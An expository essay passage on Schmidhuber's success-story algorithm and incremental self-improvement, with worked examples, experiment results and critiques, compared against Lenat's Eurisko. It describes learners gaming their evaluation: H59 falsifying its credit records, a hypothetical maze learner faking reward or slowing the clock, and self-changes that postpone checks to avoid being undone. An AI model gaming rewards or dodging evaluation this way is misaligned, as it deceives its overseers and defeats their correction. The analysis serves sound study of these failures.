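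Schmidhuber was partly right about human involvement. Eurisko judged its mathematical concepts without help, but people had more influence elsewhere. Lenat culled heuristics, and he started the work on the war game by pointing at the Games topic with a cursor. After finishing a task, Eurisko used its model of the user to decide whether the user was still interested in the topic. Lenat also lists what made a new chip component interesting, such as using less power or space to compute a familiar function. Schmidhuber's learners also depend on a person to choose the errors or rewards that drive them, but that person must choose before the run starts, while Eurisko also received guidance during the run.

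Lenat's account gives the most support to the complaint about credit assignment. Eurisko kept only crude records of what each heuristic had achieved, which H59 was able to falsify. Schmidhuber doesn't mention H59 in either passage, although it would have been his best example.

Lenat once made the kind of measurement Schmidhuber and colleagues required. He restarted Eurisko with four heuristics it had learned and measured how this early learning affected later learning. But he had to set up the comparison and sort the results himself, and he doesn't report that Eurisko used those results to change any heuristic's Worth.

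## The success-story algorithm: undoing changes that did not pay, 1994 to 1997

In November 1994 Schmidhuber wrote a report on a learner that automatically measures how its early learning affects its later learning. The learner has a single uninterrupted life, with no training sequences to repeat. A fixed routine tracks its reward and undoes changes to its policy that have not been followed by faster reward. In the revised report of January 1995, Schmidhuber called this routine the top-level credit assignment strategy. He later called it environment-independent reinforcement acceleration and, by 1997, the success-story algorithm (SSA).

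### The stack and the loop

SSA uses a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. Just before the learner changes part of its policy, it saves a copy of that part on the stack. The other items are tags, each of which records the time and the total reward collected by then.

The saved copies must be restored in reverse order. If the maze program raises the score of its left-wall rule from 500 to 510 and later to 560, it saves the 500 first and the 510 second. To undo both changes, it restores the 510 and then the 500, so the score ends at its original value.

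From time to time the learner calls SSA, which works as follows in the version that Schmidhuber and colleagues published in 1997:

1. If the stack contains no tag, SSA adds one for the present moment and stops.
2. Otherwise, it calculates the reward per unit of time since the newest tag, and the reward per unit of time since the tag below that. If there is no tag below, it counts from the start of the learner's life.
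3. If reward has come in faster since the newest tag than since the one below, SSA adds a tag for the present moment and stops.
4. If not, SSA restores every part of the policy that the learner has changed since the newest tag. It removes those copies and the tag from the stack and goes back to step 1.

Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward at time *t*, let *t*′ be the time of the newest tag, and let *t*″ be the time of the tag below it. The changes made since *t*′ survive if

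(*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*′)) / (*t* − *t*′) > (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*″)) / (*t* − *t*″).

SSA treats a tie as a failure. It keeps or undoes all the changes between two tags together, so two changes that help only in combination can both survive. It counts the time the learner spends acting and learning, as well as the time SSA itself takes to run. A change that makes the learner calculate for an hour to find slightly better routes through a maze may therefore lose to a cruder one that lets it start moving at once.

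### A worked example

Suppose the maze program earns a point for each escape and has 10 points after 100 minutes. The stack is empty, so SSA adds the tag (100, 10), and the program then makes change A.

After 200 minutes the program has 25 points. It earned 15 of them in the 100 minutes since the tag, a rate of 0.15 a minute, compared with 25/200 = 0.125 over its whole life. The rate since the tag is higher, so A stays. SSA adds the tag (200, 25), and the program makes change B. SSA runs again at 300 minutes, when the total is 37. The program then makes change C, and SSA runs its last check at 500 minutes, when the total is 45.

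| Time | Rate since the newest tag | Rate to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.15 since 100 | 0.125 since 0 | A stays |
| 300 | 0.12 since 200 | 0.135 since 100 | SSA undoes B |
| 300 | 0.135 since 100 | 0.123 since 0 | A stays |
| 500 | 0.04 since 300 | 0.0875 since 100 | SSA undoes C |
| 500 | 0.0875 since 100 | 0.09 since 0 | SSA undoes A |

After the second check, SSA adds the tag (300, 37), which it compares first at minute 500. By the end of that check, it has removed every change and restored the policy to what it was at minute 100. SSA then adds the tag (500, 45), and the program starts again from there.

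Undoing A looks unfair, because the program earned 0.15 points a minute with A alone, 50% more than before, and its rate collapsed only after C. But A is judged on the average rate over all the time since A, so the 200 bad minutes under C lower that average from 0.135 to 0.0875.

Schmidhuber wanted to judge early changes by the later ones they lead to, and A may have led to C. But SSA doesn't trace causes, so it would treat A the same way if A had nothing to do with C. It evaluates every surviving change by all later reward and failure, whatever produced them.

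The timing of the checks also affects which changes SSA undoes. If SSA had run at 350 minutes, when the program had 39 points and was still earning 0.04 points a minute, it would have undone C but kept A, because A's rate would have been 29/250 = 0.116, against 0.111 for the whole life. On these figures, A would stay after any check before about minute 416. After that, the low earnings since C would bring A's rate below the whole-life rate, and SSA would undo A too.

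B may have been harmless too. The program earned 12 points in the 100 minutes after B, more than the 10 it earned before A but fewer than the 15 between A and B. The drop from 15 to 12 could have come from harder mazes that afternoon.

Still, this record is more reliable than Eurisko's. H59 could add its name to good conjectures and leave it off bad ones, whereas a change under SSA can't control which later events go into its record. A high Worth also gave H59 more influence, while a change with a good record under SSA only stays in place.

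### Why the loop enforces the criterion

SSA looks only at the two newest tags at each comparison, yet when it stops, a condition holds for all of them. Let *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ be the times of the tags that have survived the check, from the oldest to the newest. Then

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

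This is the success-story criterion, which holds when the learner has received reward faster since the oldest surviving tag than over its whole life, faster still since the next tag, and so on up to the newest.

The rates between tags show why. When SSA runs at minute 300 in the example, the learner has earned 0.10 points a minute up to the tag at minute 100, 0.15 between the tags at 100 and 200, and 0.12 since then. The rate since minute 100 is an average of 0.15 and 0.12, so the latest rate of 0.12 could exceed that average only if it exceeded 0.15, which it doesn't. Each of SSA's comparisons therefore tests whether the learner has earned reward faster since the newest tag than between the two newest tags.

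SSA adds a tag on top of others only if the reward rate since the newest tag is higher than the rate over the interval just before that tag. The rates between tags therefore rise from the bottom of the stack to the top, and removing tags from the top doesn't change this order. When SSA stops removing tags, the rate since the newest remaining tag is higher than any of the rates between earlier tags.

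The rate since any tag is an average over all the stretches of time that followed it. Moving the starting point to the next tag removes the stretch with the lowest rate, so the average goes up. Repeating this for each tag in turn gives the whole chain.

In the 1995 version, the routine ran after every instruction, except while the learner was making a series of changes to itself. Schmidhuber explains that the routine needs a loop, rather than a single comparison of the two newest blocks of changes, because undoing a change takes time. The other rates drop while SSA restores one part of the policy, so the next older change may fail as well.

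The proof is unusual in making no assumptions about the environment. Many methods of learning from reward have guarantees only if the learner's current input contains everything relevant about its situation. But the criterion is weaker than its name suggests. It holds when SSA finishes and may fail soon afterward. As Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy or earn more in each hour than in the one before. A learner that never changes itself satisfies the criterion trivially, so they give every instruction a minimum chance of running. This keeps the learner trying changes for SSA to select from.

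### What the learner cannot change

The 1995 report calls the top-level strategy "UNMODIFIABLE", in capital letters. Eurisko had no such fixed part when H59 appeared. The learner's ordinary instructions could write only to its working memory, and a few special instructions could change the probabilities that made up its policy. No instruction could write to the stack. The learner's working memory held copies of the clock reading and the stack's height. It could overwrite these copies, but SSA used the originals.

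The learner could partly control when SSA ran, but it could not change how SSA compared the rates. Its self-modification was therefore guarded by a test that came after each change.

SSA's fixed part needs only a clock, a reward total, a stack and one inequality. Whether it undoes the right changes depends on whether the recorded times and rewards fairly measure the learner's performance, and they might not for several reasons.

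### Changes that survive by luck

Suppose change D makes the maze program a tenth slower, so it should score 0.09 points a minute instead of 0.10. The next mazes happen to be easy, so the program scores 0.11 and D passes its first check. The program then makes change E, which doubles its speed, and it scores 0.18 points a minute where it would have scored 0.20 without D. From then on, D appears to be a large improvement, because SSA compares the rate since D with the earlier 0.10 and cannot measure the 0.20.

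Schmidhuber accepts that this can happen, and says a useless or harmful change typically survives because later, better changes have made up for it. He argues that such a mistake need not be permanent, because the program may later make a change that cancels D. That would raise its rate from 0.18 to 0.20, and SSA would keep the change.

This reply is fair, but the program still has to find the right correction by chance. His later paper *Goedel Machines* concedes more generally that SSA measures usefulness by experience and does not necessarily encourage changes that are provably the best.

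More checks help to weed out lucky changes. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, stresses that the learner is prepared throughout its life to undo any earlier change. The newest changes, though, have barely been tested. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) describes learners that used SSA in mazes for up to 80 million steps. The number of surviving changes suddenly peaked at the end of these runs because SSA had not yet had time to remove the recent bad ones. The number of surviving changes at any given moment therefore overstates how many good changes the learner has made.

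Old changes have the opposite advantage, since their age makes them harder to undo. In the 1995 experiments SSA rarely undid any but the ten most recent blocks of changes. Once the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 looked permanent. They may have been good changes, but their age would have protected them anyway. A learner might earn 0.10 points a step before a change and 0.12 after it. If it made the change 1,000 steps ago, 200 steps without reward are enough to bring the average since the change down to 0.10. If it made the change a million steps ago, it takes 200,000.

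Because of this stability, Schmidhuber proposed letting new entries overwrite the oldest ones if memory ran short. SSA could then no longer undo the changes recorded in the overwritten entries, and only the learner itself could reverse them. His experiments never came close to filling the stack.

### When the world gets better or worse

SSA compares the learner with its own past, though the ideal comparison would be with how the learner would be doing now without the change. The past is a reasonable substitute in a stable world but can be a poor one when the world is changing.

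Suppose the mazes get steadily harder, so that the program's rate would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 if it did nothing. The program makes a change that holds the rate at 0.13. SSA undoes the change because 0.13 is less than 0.15. If the mazes get easier instead, any change that isn't too harmful will pass, including one that does nothing.

A new task can have the same effect as a worsening environment. Schmidhuber replied in 1995 that the learner can't know whether its reward fell because somebody changed the task or because of something it did long ago. SSA will undo changes, starting with the newest, until the policy contains what is useful for both tasks. He thought it would undo everything only if nothing from the first task helped with the second. An outside teacher who knew better could forbid the undoing.

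That seems too optimistic. SSA responds to reward rates, and a new task may offer less reward. If the program used to get 0.15 points a minute and even the best possible policy gets at most 0.05 in the new mazes, SSA will eventually undo every change the program made while it was getting more than 0.05, no matter how much that change helps in the new mazes.

This problem arose in a small modern reconstruction, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*. It uses a five-by-five maze in which the goal moves from corner to corner, with 200 attempts for each corner. With the strict criterion, the first few attempts at each new corner led SSA to undo every change on the stack. The program therefore gives every change at least 200 steps before SSA can test it. The table shows how often the learner reached the goal in the last fifth of its attempts at each corner, averaged over ten runs.

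| Corner | With SSA | Without SSA | Starting afresh at each corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Third | 43% | 50% | 100% |
| Fourth | 90% | 63% | 100% |

Without SSA, the learner often kept heading for the previous corner. SSA corrected much of this, although it did slightly worse at the third corner, where the policy left after so much undoing was fragile. Forgetting everything worked best. In a maze this small, the learner can find each corner from scratch, so bad habits hurt it more than experience helps. These results don't contradict the 1997 experiments, which used longer tasks and a different method of making changes. They do show that the published criterion needs enough time between checks to work properly.

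### Damage and false reward

SSA restores only the policy. If a robot in a maze tries a new policy and drives down a flight of stairs, SSA can bring back the old policy, but the robot is still at the bottom of the stairs. For this purpose, the learner's working memory is also part of the outside world. The 1995 learner never cleared it, so whatever a bad change had written there stayed after SSA undid the change. The old policy therefore resumes in a different situation from the one in which it earned its record, and it may do worse than before.

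Schmidhuber acknowledges that life is one-way and that SSA controls a complex world only by controlling a small part of it. He hoped the learner would develop its own ways of repairing damage, since SSA would keep a change that repaired damage and sped up reward. This can work for a cluttered memory, but not for a mistake that ends the learner's life, because SSA acts only after the event.

A learner that could inflate its own reward would be a worse problem. Suppose the maze program learns to rock back and forth beside the exit, which triggers the sensor that counts escapes. The recorded reward would rise sharply, and SSA would keep the change as its greatest success so far. SSA would also undo any later change that stopped the rocking, because the recorded reward rate would fall. Slowing the clock would work just as well, because it would raise the reward per unit of measured time without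 any extra reward.

This is an inference from the rule and did not happen in Schmidhuber's experiments. His learners had no instruction for writing to the reward total, so they could not have edited the record directly, as H59 did. But protecting the record doesn't help if false information enters it through the proper channel.

### Searching for maze programs

SSA works regardless of what produces the changes, so a designer can combine it with almost any learning method. In the first of their 1997 experiments on learning from a series of tasks, Schmidhuber and colleagues combined it with Levin search, a program-search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973.

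Levin search tries programs, dividing its time among them according to their probability, which is the chance of producing them by picking instructions at random. Short programs are usually more probable than long ones. The search runs in phases, and the available time doubles with each one. In the 1997 version, the phases are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A program with a probability of 1 in 1,000 first runs in phase 1,024, with a limit of about 200 steps. In the same phase, a program with a probability of 1 in 100 may run for about 2,000 steps. Programs that never halt don't stall the search, because it stops them when they reach their time limit.

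For a broad class of problems, no method is faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor as the problems grow. But the constant can be enormous, and Levin search is fast only if some short, quick program solves the problem.

The researchers first tried Levin search without SSA on a maze with 952 open squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the squares to its left and right were free. It had eight instructions such as "walk forward until the left side is free, then turn left", and a ninth that jumped back to an earlier instruction a set number of times. Hitting a wall ended the attempt.

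Levin search found a shortest path, 127 steps long, after about 97 million steps. Its program moved the agent to the fifth opening on the left and turned it left, six times in all. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, needed only about 695,000 steps on average when given its exact position. With limited sensory input like the agent's, it had not solved the maze after a billion steps. The maze gives Levin search an advantage because it looks complicated but can be solved by a very short program.

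Plain Levin search learns nothing from one problem to the next. The adaptive version has a fixed rule for that. Whenever the search finds a solution, the rule raises the probability of each instruction in the successful program at the position where it occurred:

new probability = old probability + *γ* × (1 − old probability),

where *γ* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probabilities of the other instructions at that position by 1 − *γ*. With nine equally likely instructions and a rate of 0.2, the successful instruction goes from 11 to 29 per cent and each of the others drops to 9.

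The policy here is the table of probabilities. The learner could not alter Levin search or the rule for adjusting the table, so the experiment tests how well SSA protects a policy from harmful changes made by a fixed learning rule. It does not test SSA on a learner that rewrites its own learning rule.

### Seven goals in forty epochs

The main experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, numbered in order of distance from the start. The learner had to find goals 1 to 4 in each of the first ten rounds, or epochs. It then had ten epochs with goals 1 to 5, ten with goals 1 to 6, and ten with all seven. The reward for reaching a goal was 1 divided by the length of the path.

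Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. In one, they reset the probabilities whenever the set of goals changed, so the learner could use only experience from the current set. In the other, the learner carried everything over from one set to the next. They counted the steps the learner took in all 40 epochs, including those in failed programs.

| | Steps without SSA | Steps with SSA |
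|---|---|---|
| Reset for each new set | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Everything carried over | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |

Without SSA, keeping the experience from earlier sets was slightly worse than throwing it away, but with SSA it was clearly better, at least in total. The learner with SSA needed less than half as many steps as it did when it carried everything over without SSA.

Goal 5 shows how. The simplest program that reaches it has four instructions:

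1. Walk until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump back to instruction 1, with the repeat count set to 11.
3. Walk until blocked, then turn right.
4. Walk until blocked, then turn right.

The best program for goal 6 is the same except for the last instruction, which must jump back to instruction 3 with a count of 3. To make this one change, the search has to pick the jump, its destination and its count, each from a separate set of probabilities. Each success at goal 5 also makes the jump less likely in the fourth position. At a learning rate of 0.2, ten successes cut that probability to about a tenth of its former value, so a search that depends on the jump takes roughly nine times as long.

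This is overfitting, in which a learner adapts so closely to one problem that it gets worse at others. Another program for goal 5 ends with a jump to instruction 3 and a count of 1. It is less simple, but only its count has to change to reach goal 6.

SSA uses no information about jumps or goals. After the learner had settled on the simplest program, it went a long time without enough new reward. This lowers the reward rates since the newest tags fastest. Suppose the learner has earned 12 points in the last 1,000 steps and 100 in the last 10,000, which gives rates of 0.012 and 0.010. After another 1,000 steps without reward, the rates are 0.006 and 0.0091, and the newer changes fail SSA's test. In the experiment, SSA undid the recent adjustments in this way before the learner had found goal 6. The jump became more likely again, and the search sped up. The first epoch with six goals took 85,000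 steps with SSA and 192,000 without it, when the learner carried everything over.

SSA did not remove all the harm from carrying over experience. In the first epoch with five goals, the learner that kept its experience from goals 1 to 4 took 345,000 steps even with SSA, while the one that started afresh took 237,000. The learner that carried everything over also had somewhat longer searches in the last epoch of each set. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed this to "evolutionary ballast", meaning leftovers from earlier solutions that help to find an acceptable program quickly but make it harder to find the best one.

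The comparison uses the best learning rate for each version, chosen after trying 95 rates, and gives single totals without showing how much they vary between runs. It covers only one maze and one sequence of goals with similar solutions, so speedup factors like 2.1 don't mean much elsewhere. The results at the other learning rates are more convincing. With SSA, the learner solved every task at all of them within 100 million steps. Without it, when everything carried over, only small rates worked, and large ones left many goals unsolved. This matters because nobody knows the best rate in advance. A learner that can undo its mistakes can also risk bigger changes. When everything carried over, the best rate was 0.05 without SSA and 0.2 with it.

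After the 40 epochs, the learner that started afresh with each set had 61 changes to its probabilities still in force with SSA, compared with 377 without. When everything carried over, the figures were 63 and 996. Schmidhuber and colleagues conclude that SSA keeps about 16 per cent of all changes in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. The counts come from separate runs with different learning rates, so the percentages are only approximate. But the learner with 63 changes found the goals in less than half the steps of the one with 996, so most of the changes the fixed rule made to the latter were evidently not worth keeping.

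## Incremental self-improvement: a policy that edits its own learning rules

An incremental self-improvement (IS) policy is a table of probabilities for choosing instructions, and some of these instructions change the table. They replace the fixed rule that adjusted the learner's probabilities in the maze experiments. Schmidhuber described the first version of IS in 1995, in the same report as SSA, and he and his colleagues published a simpler one in 1997.

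### A program drawn at random

For an arithmetic task, the 1997 learner has seven work cells, which hold its inputs and results, and 50 program cells, which hold its program. An instruction pointer marks the program cell that comes next. Each instruction takes up four program cells, one for the instruction itself and three for its arguments, which usually specify the work cells to use. There are seven instructions:

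| Number | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add | adds the numbers in two work cells and writes the result into a third |
| 1 | Sub | does the same with subtraction |
| 2 | Mul | does the same with multiplication |
| 3 | Mov | copies one work cell into another |
| 4 | JumpHome | sends the pointer back to the first program cell |
| 5 | IncProb | raises one probability in the table |
| 6 | EndSelfMod | ends a series of changes to the table |

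Each time this learner uses a program cell, it draws a number from 0 to 6 according to seven probabilities that belong to that cell. In an ordinary computer, the cell would keep the same contents until something overwrote them. If the learner draws 1, 2, 1 and 6 from the first four cells, it subtracts the number in work cell 1 from the number in work cell 2 and writes the result into work cell 6. The pointer then moves to the next instruction.

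Every probability starts at one in seven, so a new learner acts at random. Eventually it draws a 5 where an instruction belongs, and that instruction changes its policy.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the learner draws 5, 1, 1 and 5. The first 5 is the code for the instruction IncProb, and the other three numbers are its arguments. IncProb multiplies the first argument by seven and adds the second to find the program cell it will change, which here is cell 8. The third argument, 5, is the number that becomes more likely in that cell, so IncProb will make itself more likely there.

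1. The learner saves the seven probabilities of cell 8 on SSA's stack.
2. It raises the probability of a 5 by 15 per cent, from 0.143 to 0.164.
3. The seven probabilities now add up to 1.021, so it divides each of them by that total. The probability of a 5 becomes 0.161, and that of every other number becomes 0.140.

On later passes, the learner is slightly more likely to change itself when it reaches cell 8, where the third instruction begins. That change might make a multiplication more likely in cell 12, or it might alter the arguments of another IncProb and so affect which changes follow. The same instruction can make both kinds of change, much as Eurisko's heuristics worked on concepts and on other heuristics.

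The 1995 language gives the policy more control. One instruction raises a probability and another lowers it, by anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Both read the size of the change from a work cell, along with the program cell and the number whose probability will change. An input from the environment can therefore influence how the learner modifies itself. Another instruction copies a probability into a work cell, so the learner can inspect its own policy. In the 1997 arithmetic task, the change is always 15 per cent, so the learner can change where and how often it modifies itself, but not by how much.

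No probability may fall below 0.001, so the learner can still draw IncProb after a run of bad changes. Every sequence of instructions stays possible, and learning only changes how likely each one is.

Because of the minimum probability, none of the seven numbers can have a probability above 0.994. A program of five instructions needs 20 draws. Even if all the right numbers have reached 0.994, all 20 draws come out as intended only 89 per cent of the time.

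### Influence over the timing of the test

In the 1995 version, the first change to the table starts a series of self-changes, and SSA does nothing until the policy draws EndSelfMod. SSA then runs after every instruction until the next series starts. Because the table also holds the probabilities of EndSelfMod, a self-change can bring SSA's next test forward or delay it.

Schmidhuber gives two reasons for this arrangement. The first is that reward may arrive long after the change that earned it. SSA undoes any series that has produced no reward since it began, because a reward rate of zero can't beat any earlier rate. If the learner makes a good change 300 steps before the next reward and ends the series at once, SSA undoes the change. He wanted the learner to find out for itself how long to wait.

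He also wanted the learner to be able to make several changes before a test, since some changes help only in combination. If an instruction adds the wrong two work cells when it should multiply the right two, correcting only the operation or only the arguments may make the answers worse.

*A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (Schmidhuber, 1999) uses the term "checkpoints" for the times when SSA runs. SSA doesn't undo anything between checkpoints, so delaying the next one protects old changes as well as new ones. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's changes to itself can temporarily protect it from evaluation.

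This could have led to another H59, but two things limit it. SSA counts the time spent waiting, so a policy that puts off its test for 2,000 steps without earning anything must make up for those steps later. The delay also earns the policy nothing, whereas H59 collected false credits.

The minimum probability also keeps the expected delay finite. In the 1995 experiments, EndSelfMod had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected at every instruction, however the policy had changed itself, so a series lasted at most 1,000 instructions on average. That is a few thousand steps in a life of a billion.

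Short delays are safe but of little use when rewards are rare. In the 1995 grid task, a learner acting at random reached the goal about once every 12,600 steps, and at first it had a 1 in 21 chance of drawing EndSelfMod at each instruction. Nearly all of its early series must have ended before any reward came, and SSA would have undone them whatever their merits. A series could pass this first test only if it was still open when the agent happened to reach the goal.

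The 1997 version handles late rewards differently. EndSelfMod takes an argument from 1 to 6, the number of further non-zero rewards the learner must receive before SSA runs. This allows time for a change to affect rewards, but the wait can be very long. If a change ruins the policy, rewards become scarce and SSA is delayed when the learner needs it. The learner can't repair the damage in the meantime, because IncProb has no effect until SSA runs. The minimum probability still gives the ruined policy some chance of earning rewards, so the wait should end eventually, though perhaps not within a reasonable time.

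That follows from the rules, but the published results don't mention it happening. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers fixed the wait at five rewards, so the policy controlled only the point at which a series of changes ended.

In a 2011 summary, Schmidhuber writes that the method learns to extend its evaluations until its reward statistics are reliable. The design allows this, but the 1995 and 1997 papers give no figures showing how long the policies delayed SSA or whether the delays grew longer when rewards were less reliable.

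### Thirty variables and a small grid

Schmidhuber tested the first version on two tasks, which he described as "not designed to impress but to illustrate". In the first, the environment contains 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 steps, the learner receives a point for each variable that contains its own number, and the environment then resets them all to zero, so variable 0 starts out correct. Only one of the 19 instructions can write to the variables, and it earns a point only if its two arguments lead to the same number.

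The learner ran for a billion steps, about half a day on a workstation of the time. With self-modification, it collected 18.7 million of a possible 30 million points. Schmidhuber also ran it with the two probability-changing instructions switched off, so that it acted at random throughout. In that run it collected 1.41 million points, about a million of which came from variable 0.

The learner averaged 1.4 points per payoff at the start, 10.5 after the first 1% of its run, and 23.7 at the end, when the average was still rising. It made 36,729 changes to its table in the first million steps and 9,045 in the second million, and SSA undid almost all of them. After two million steps, the stack held 49 entries.

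The second task is a nine-by-six grid with seven blocked squares. An agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and then returns to the start. It can sense only whether it is at the goal and whether the four neighbouring squares are free, so it cannot tell many of the squares apart.

| Steps from start to goal | Without self-modification | With self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12,637 | 79.7 by the end |
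| Best single trial | 168 | 22 |

The average of 79.7 includes the time SSA takes. The printed payoff total for the run without self-modification is about ten times too high for trials averaging 12,637 steps, so it is safer to compare trial lengths.

The improvement is large, but the shortest route takes only 14 moves, so after a billion steps the average trial was still more than five times longer than necessary. Schmidhuber also ran a version with unreliable inputs, which improved much more slowly at first. After about a billion steps, however, its best trial took 20 steps, compared with 22 for the version with reliable inputs. These are single runs, but they suggest that the learner relied more on a fixed habit of moving in roughly the right directions than on its inputs.

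Progress came in bursts in both tasks. On the grid, the record stood at 83 steps for more than five million steps, which was longer than the learner's life up to then. It then fell to 32 in six improvements within about two and a half million steps. Schmidhuber compares such bursts to scientific revolutions, in which one discovery makes a series of smaller ones possible.

A single change could also explain the burst of records. Each record is the luckiest of many partly random trials. If one change shortens the typical trial, luckier trials will probably break the record several times in quick succession, without any further learning. In Schmidhuber's favour, the stack grew from 25 entries to 32 during the burst, so the learner was adding changes that SSA kept. But the records alone don't show that the first change helped it find the later ones.

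### From a sum to an eighth power

In the 1997 arithmetic experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the learner five formulas of increasing difficulty:

- *x* + *y*
- *x* + *y* − *z*
- (*x* + *y* − *z*)²
- (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁴
- (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸

Each trial put random values of *x*, *y* and *z* into work cells 0, 1 and 2. When work cell 6 contained the right answer to within 0.0001, the learner earned a point and the trial ended. The trials began with the first formula. Whenever the rate of reward had risen enough over the last two trials, the share of the next formula rose by one percentage point.

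After 940 million instruction cycles and about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the last formula almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracts *y* from *z*, subtracts the result from *x*, and then multiplies work cell 6 by itself three times before jumping back to the start. The final probabilities imply that about 73 per cent of passes through the five arithmetic instructions follow this program exactly. When a pass deviates, the learner can usually try again.

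The researchers estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution to the last formula, so they credit IS with a speed-up factor of about a billion. The number of trials can be reconstructed from the length of the program, which needs five instructions of four cells each. With seven possible numbers per cell, 20 cells allow 7²⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10¹⁶.

But random search starts from nothing, whereas the learner could already compute the previous formula when it reached the last one. It only had to find one more multiplication among 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations. Much of the speed-up must therefore come from the order of the tasks and from keeping what worked on the earlier ones. A learner with a fixed learning rule can also build on earlier tasks in this way, as the maze experiments had shown.

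The learner changed its table about 500,000 times and ended up with a nearly perfect program, although only about 200 of the changes were still in force at the end. The stack grew and shrank along the way, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to SSA keeping changes that were still useful and removing those that suited earlier formulas too closely.

However, the figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At 15 per cent a time, it takes about 50 increases to raise a probability from one in seven to 0.994. The final program depends on 21 program cells, most at or near that maximum, so it should have needed close to a thousand surviving increases. Perhaps one stack entry could cover several changes, or the program that ran used larger steps than the published one. In either case, only a tiny proportion of the changes would have survived.

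### Several learners in one world

Other experiments placed several IS learners in the same environment, where each learner's task changes as the others learn. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1996), in *Simple principles of metalearning*, put two agents in a 600 by 500 pixel space with obstacles, keys and doors. The first agent must find its key and open a door for the second. The second goes through, finds another key, and opens another door to clear the way to the goal. The agent that touches the goal gets 5 points and the other gets 3, so they have a reason to cooperate and a smaller reason to compete.

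At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, falling to about 5,000 cycles. This result is an average over four simulations, whereas Schmidhuber had described individual runs in 1995. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

It is the most impressive of the IS results, but the agents had useful abilities from the start. They could see obstacles, keys, doors and the goal up to 50 pixels ahead, and they had instructions for turning relative to a key, a door or the goal. Someone who already knew what mattered in this world chose those instructions.

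In the other experiment, three agents chase one another, and each is both hunter and prey. An agent gains a point when it catches its prey and loses one when its hunter catches it. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that all three stacks tended to keep growing as the agents discovered better strategies. They explain that each agent first collects a lot of negative reward and then finds changes that reduce its losses.

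A growing stack is weak evidence of better play in a game like this. Every catch adds a point for one agent and removes one from another, so the three agents' rewards over any period add up to zero. They can't all have earned reward faster since a given moment than before it. All three can still satisfy SSA's criterion, because each has its own tags and can measure its progress from a different low point. The agents may well have improved at hunting and escaping, but a match between a late version of an agent and an early one would test this better than the stacks do.

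### Whether the learners learned to learn

The 1995 comparisons show only that the learners learned. The baseline was a learner with its probability-changing instructions switched off, which can't improve at all, so ordinary learning could explain any difference. Showing that a policy benefits from editing its own learning rules would require comparing it with a good learner whose rules stay fixed. For example, a fixed routine could make random changes to the same table at a steady rate, with SSA undoing those that didn't improve reward. Neither the 1995 report nor the 1997 paper compares IS with such a learner.

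In 1995 Schmidhuber wrote that he was not attempting a statistically significant evaluation or a comparison with other learning systems. He also advised readers not to expect his low-level instructions to solve real problems, which would need more powerful instructions. By 2020 he was describing the method as having worked well in challenging experiments, despite the cost of computing in the 1990s. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* describes harder tasks of the same kind, difficult mazes in which plain IS improved early and then stalled.

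Part of the disagreement is about what "learning to learn" means. IS meets the definition Schmidhuber and colleagues use, because SSA does the measuring and selecting that the definition requires. But a system could meet this definition without becoming a better learner, if the only changes that survived were ones that improved its task performance.

The best direct evidence would be surviving changes that made later self-changes more successful. After 80 million steps of the 30-variable task, Schmidhuber found 167 entries on the stack. Five changed the probability of the probability-raising instruction in one cell, and eight changed the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. He interprets entries like these as the learner fine-tuning its own search.

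The numbers can be explained without that interpretation. The learner had 19 instructions. If the surviving changes had been spread evenly across them, these two would account for about 18 of the 167 entries, and Schmidhuber counts 13. Five changes to the same cell do look less like chance. He doesn't say whether the eight changes made EndSelfMod more or less likely. If they made it less likely, they also postponed SSA's tests, and that delay might have helped them survive.

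Schmidhuber and colleagues see another sign of learning to learn in a graph of how often the arithmetic learner executed IncProb. The frequency rose sharply soon after the start and fell near the end. They interpret this to mean that the learner first discovered that changing itself was useful and later that there was little left to learn, but they caution that the graph gives only a vague idea of what was going on.

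Faster rewards may explain the rise more simply. The minimum probability alone should have made the learner draw IncProb at least once every 1,000 instructions, or about 940,000 times in its life. The researchers count only about 500,000 self-changes, so they must have left out the draws that had no effect because the learner was waiting for SSA. If the graph leaves them out too, the frequency depends on how fast rewards arrive. After each series of changes, IncProb stayed off until the learner had earned five rewards. Once the learner could add *x* and *y*, it earned them much sooner, so IncProb was on more of the time even if its probability had not changed.

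The fall near the end could be a by-product as well. The probabilities in a cell always add up to 1, and most of the probability in the finished program's cells goes to arithmetic, which leaves little for IncProb whether or not the learner had found out that it had nothing more to learn. The pattern also differs between experiments. In 1995, the number of self-changes per million steps dropped at the start and later rose somewhat.

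Even if the policy did adjust the frequency of IncProb because doing so increased reward, that would be a modest kind of learning to learn. The 1997 paper compares it to earlier evolutionary programs that tune their own mutation rates, and adds that IS also learns where in the policy to concentrate its changes. Tuning a rate doesn't meet the stricter standard that Schmidhuber later set, so evidence of learning to learn in that sense has to come from which parts of the policy IS changed.

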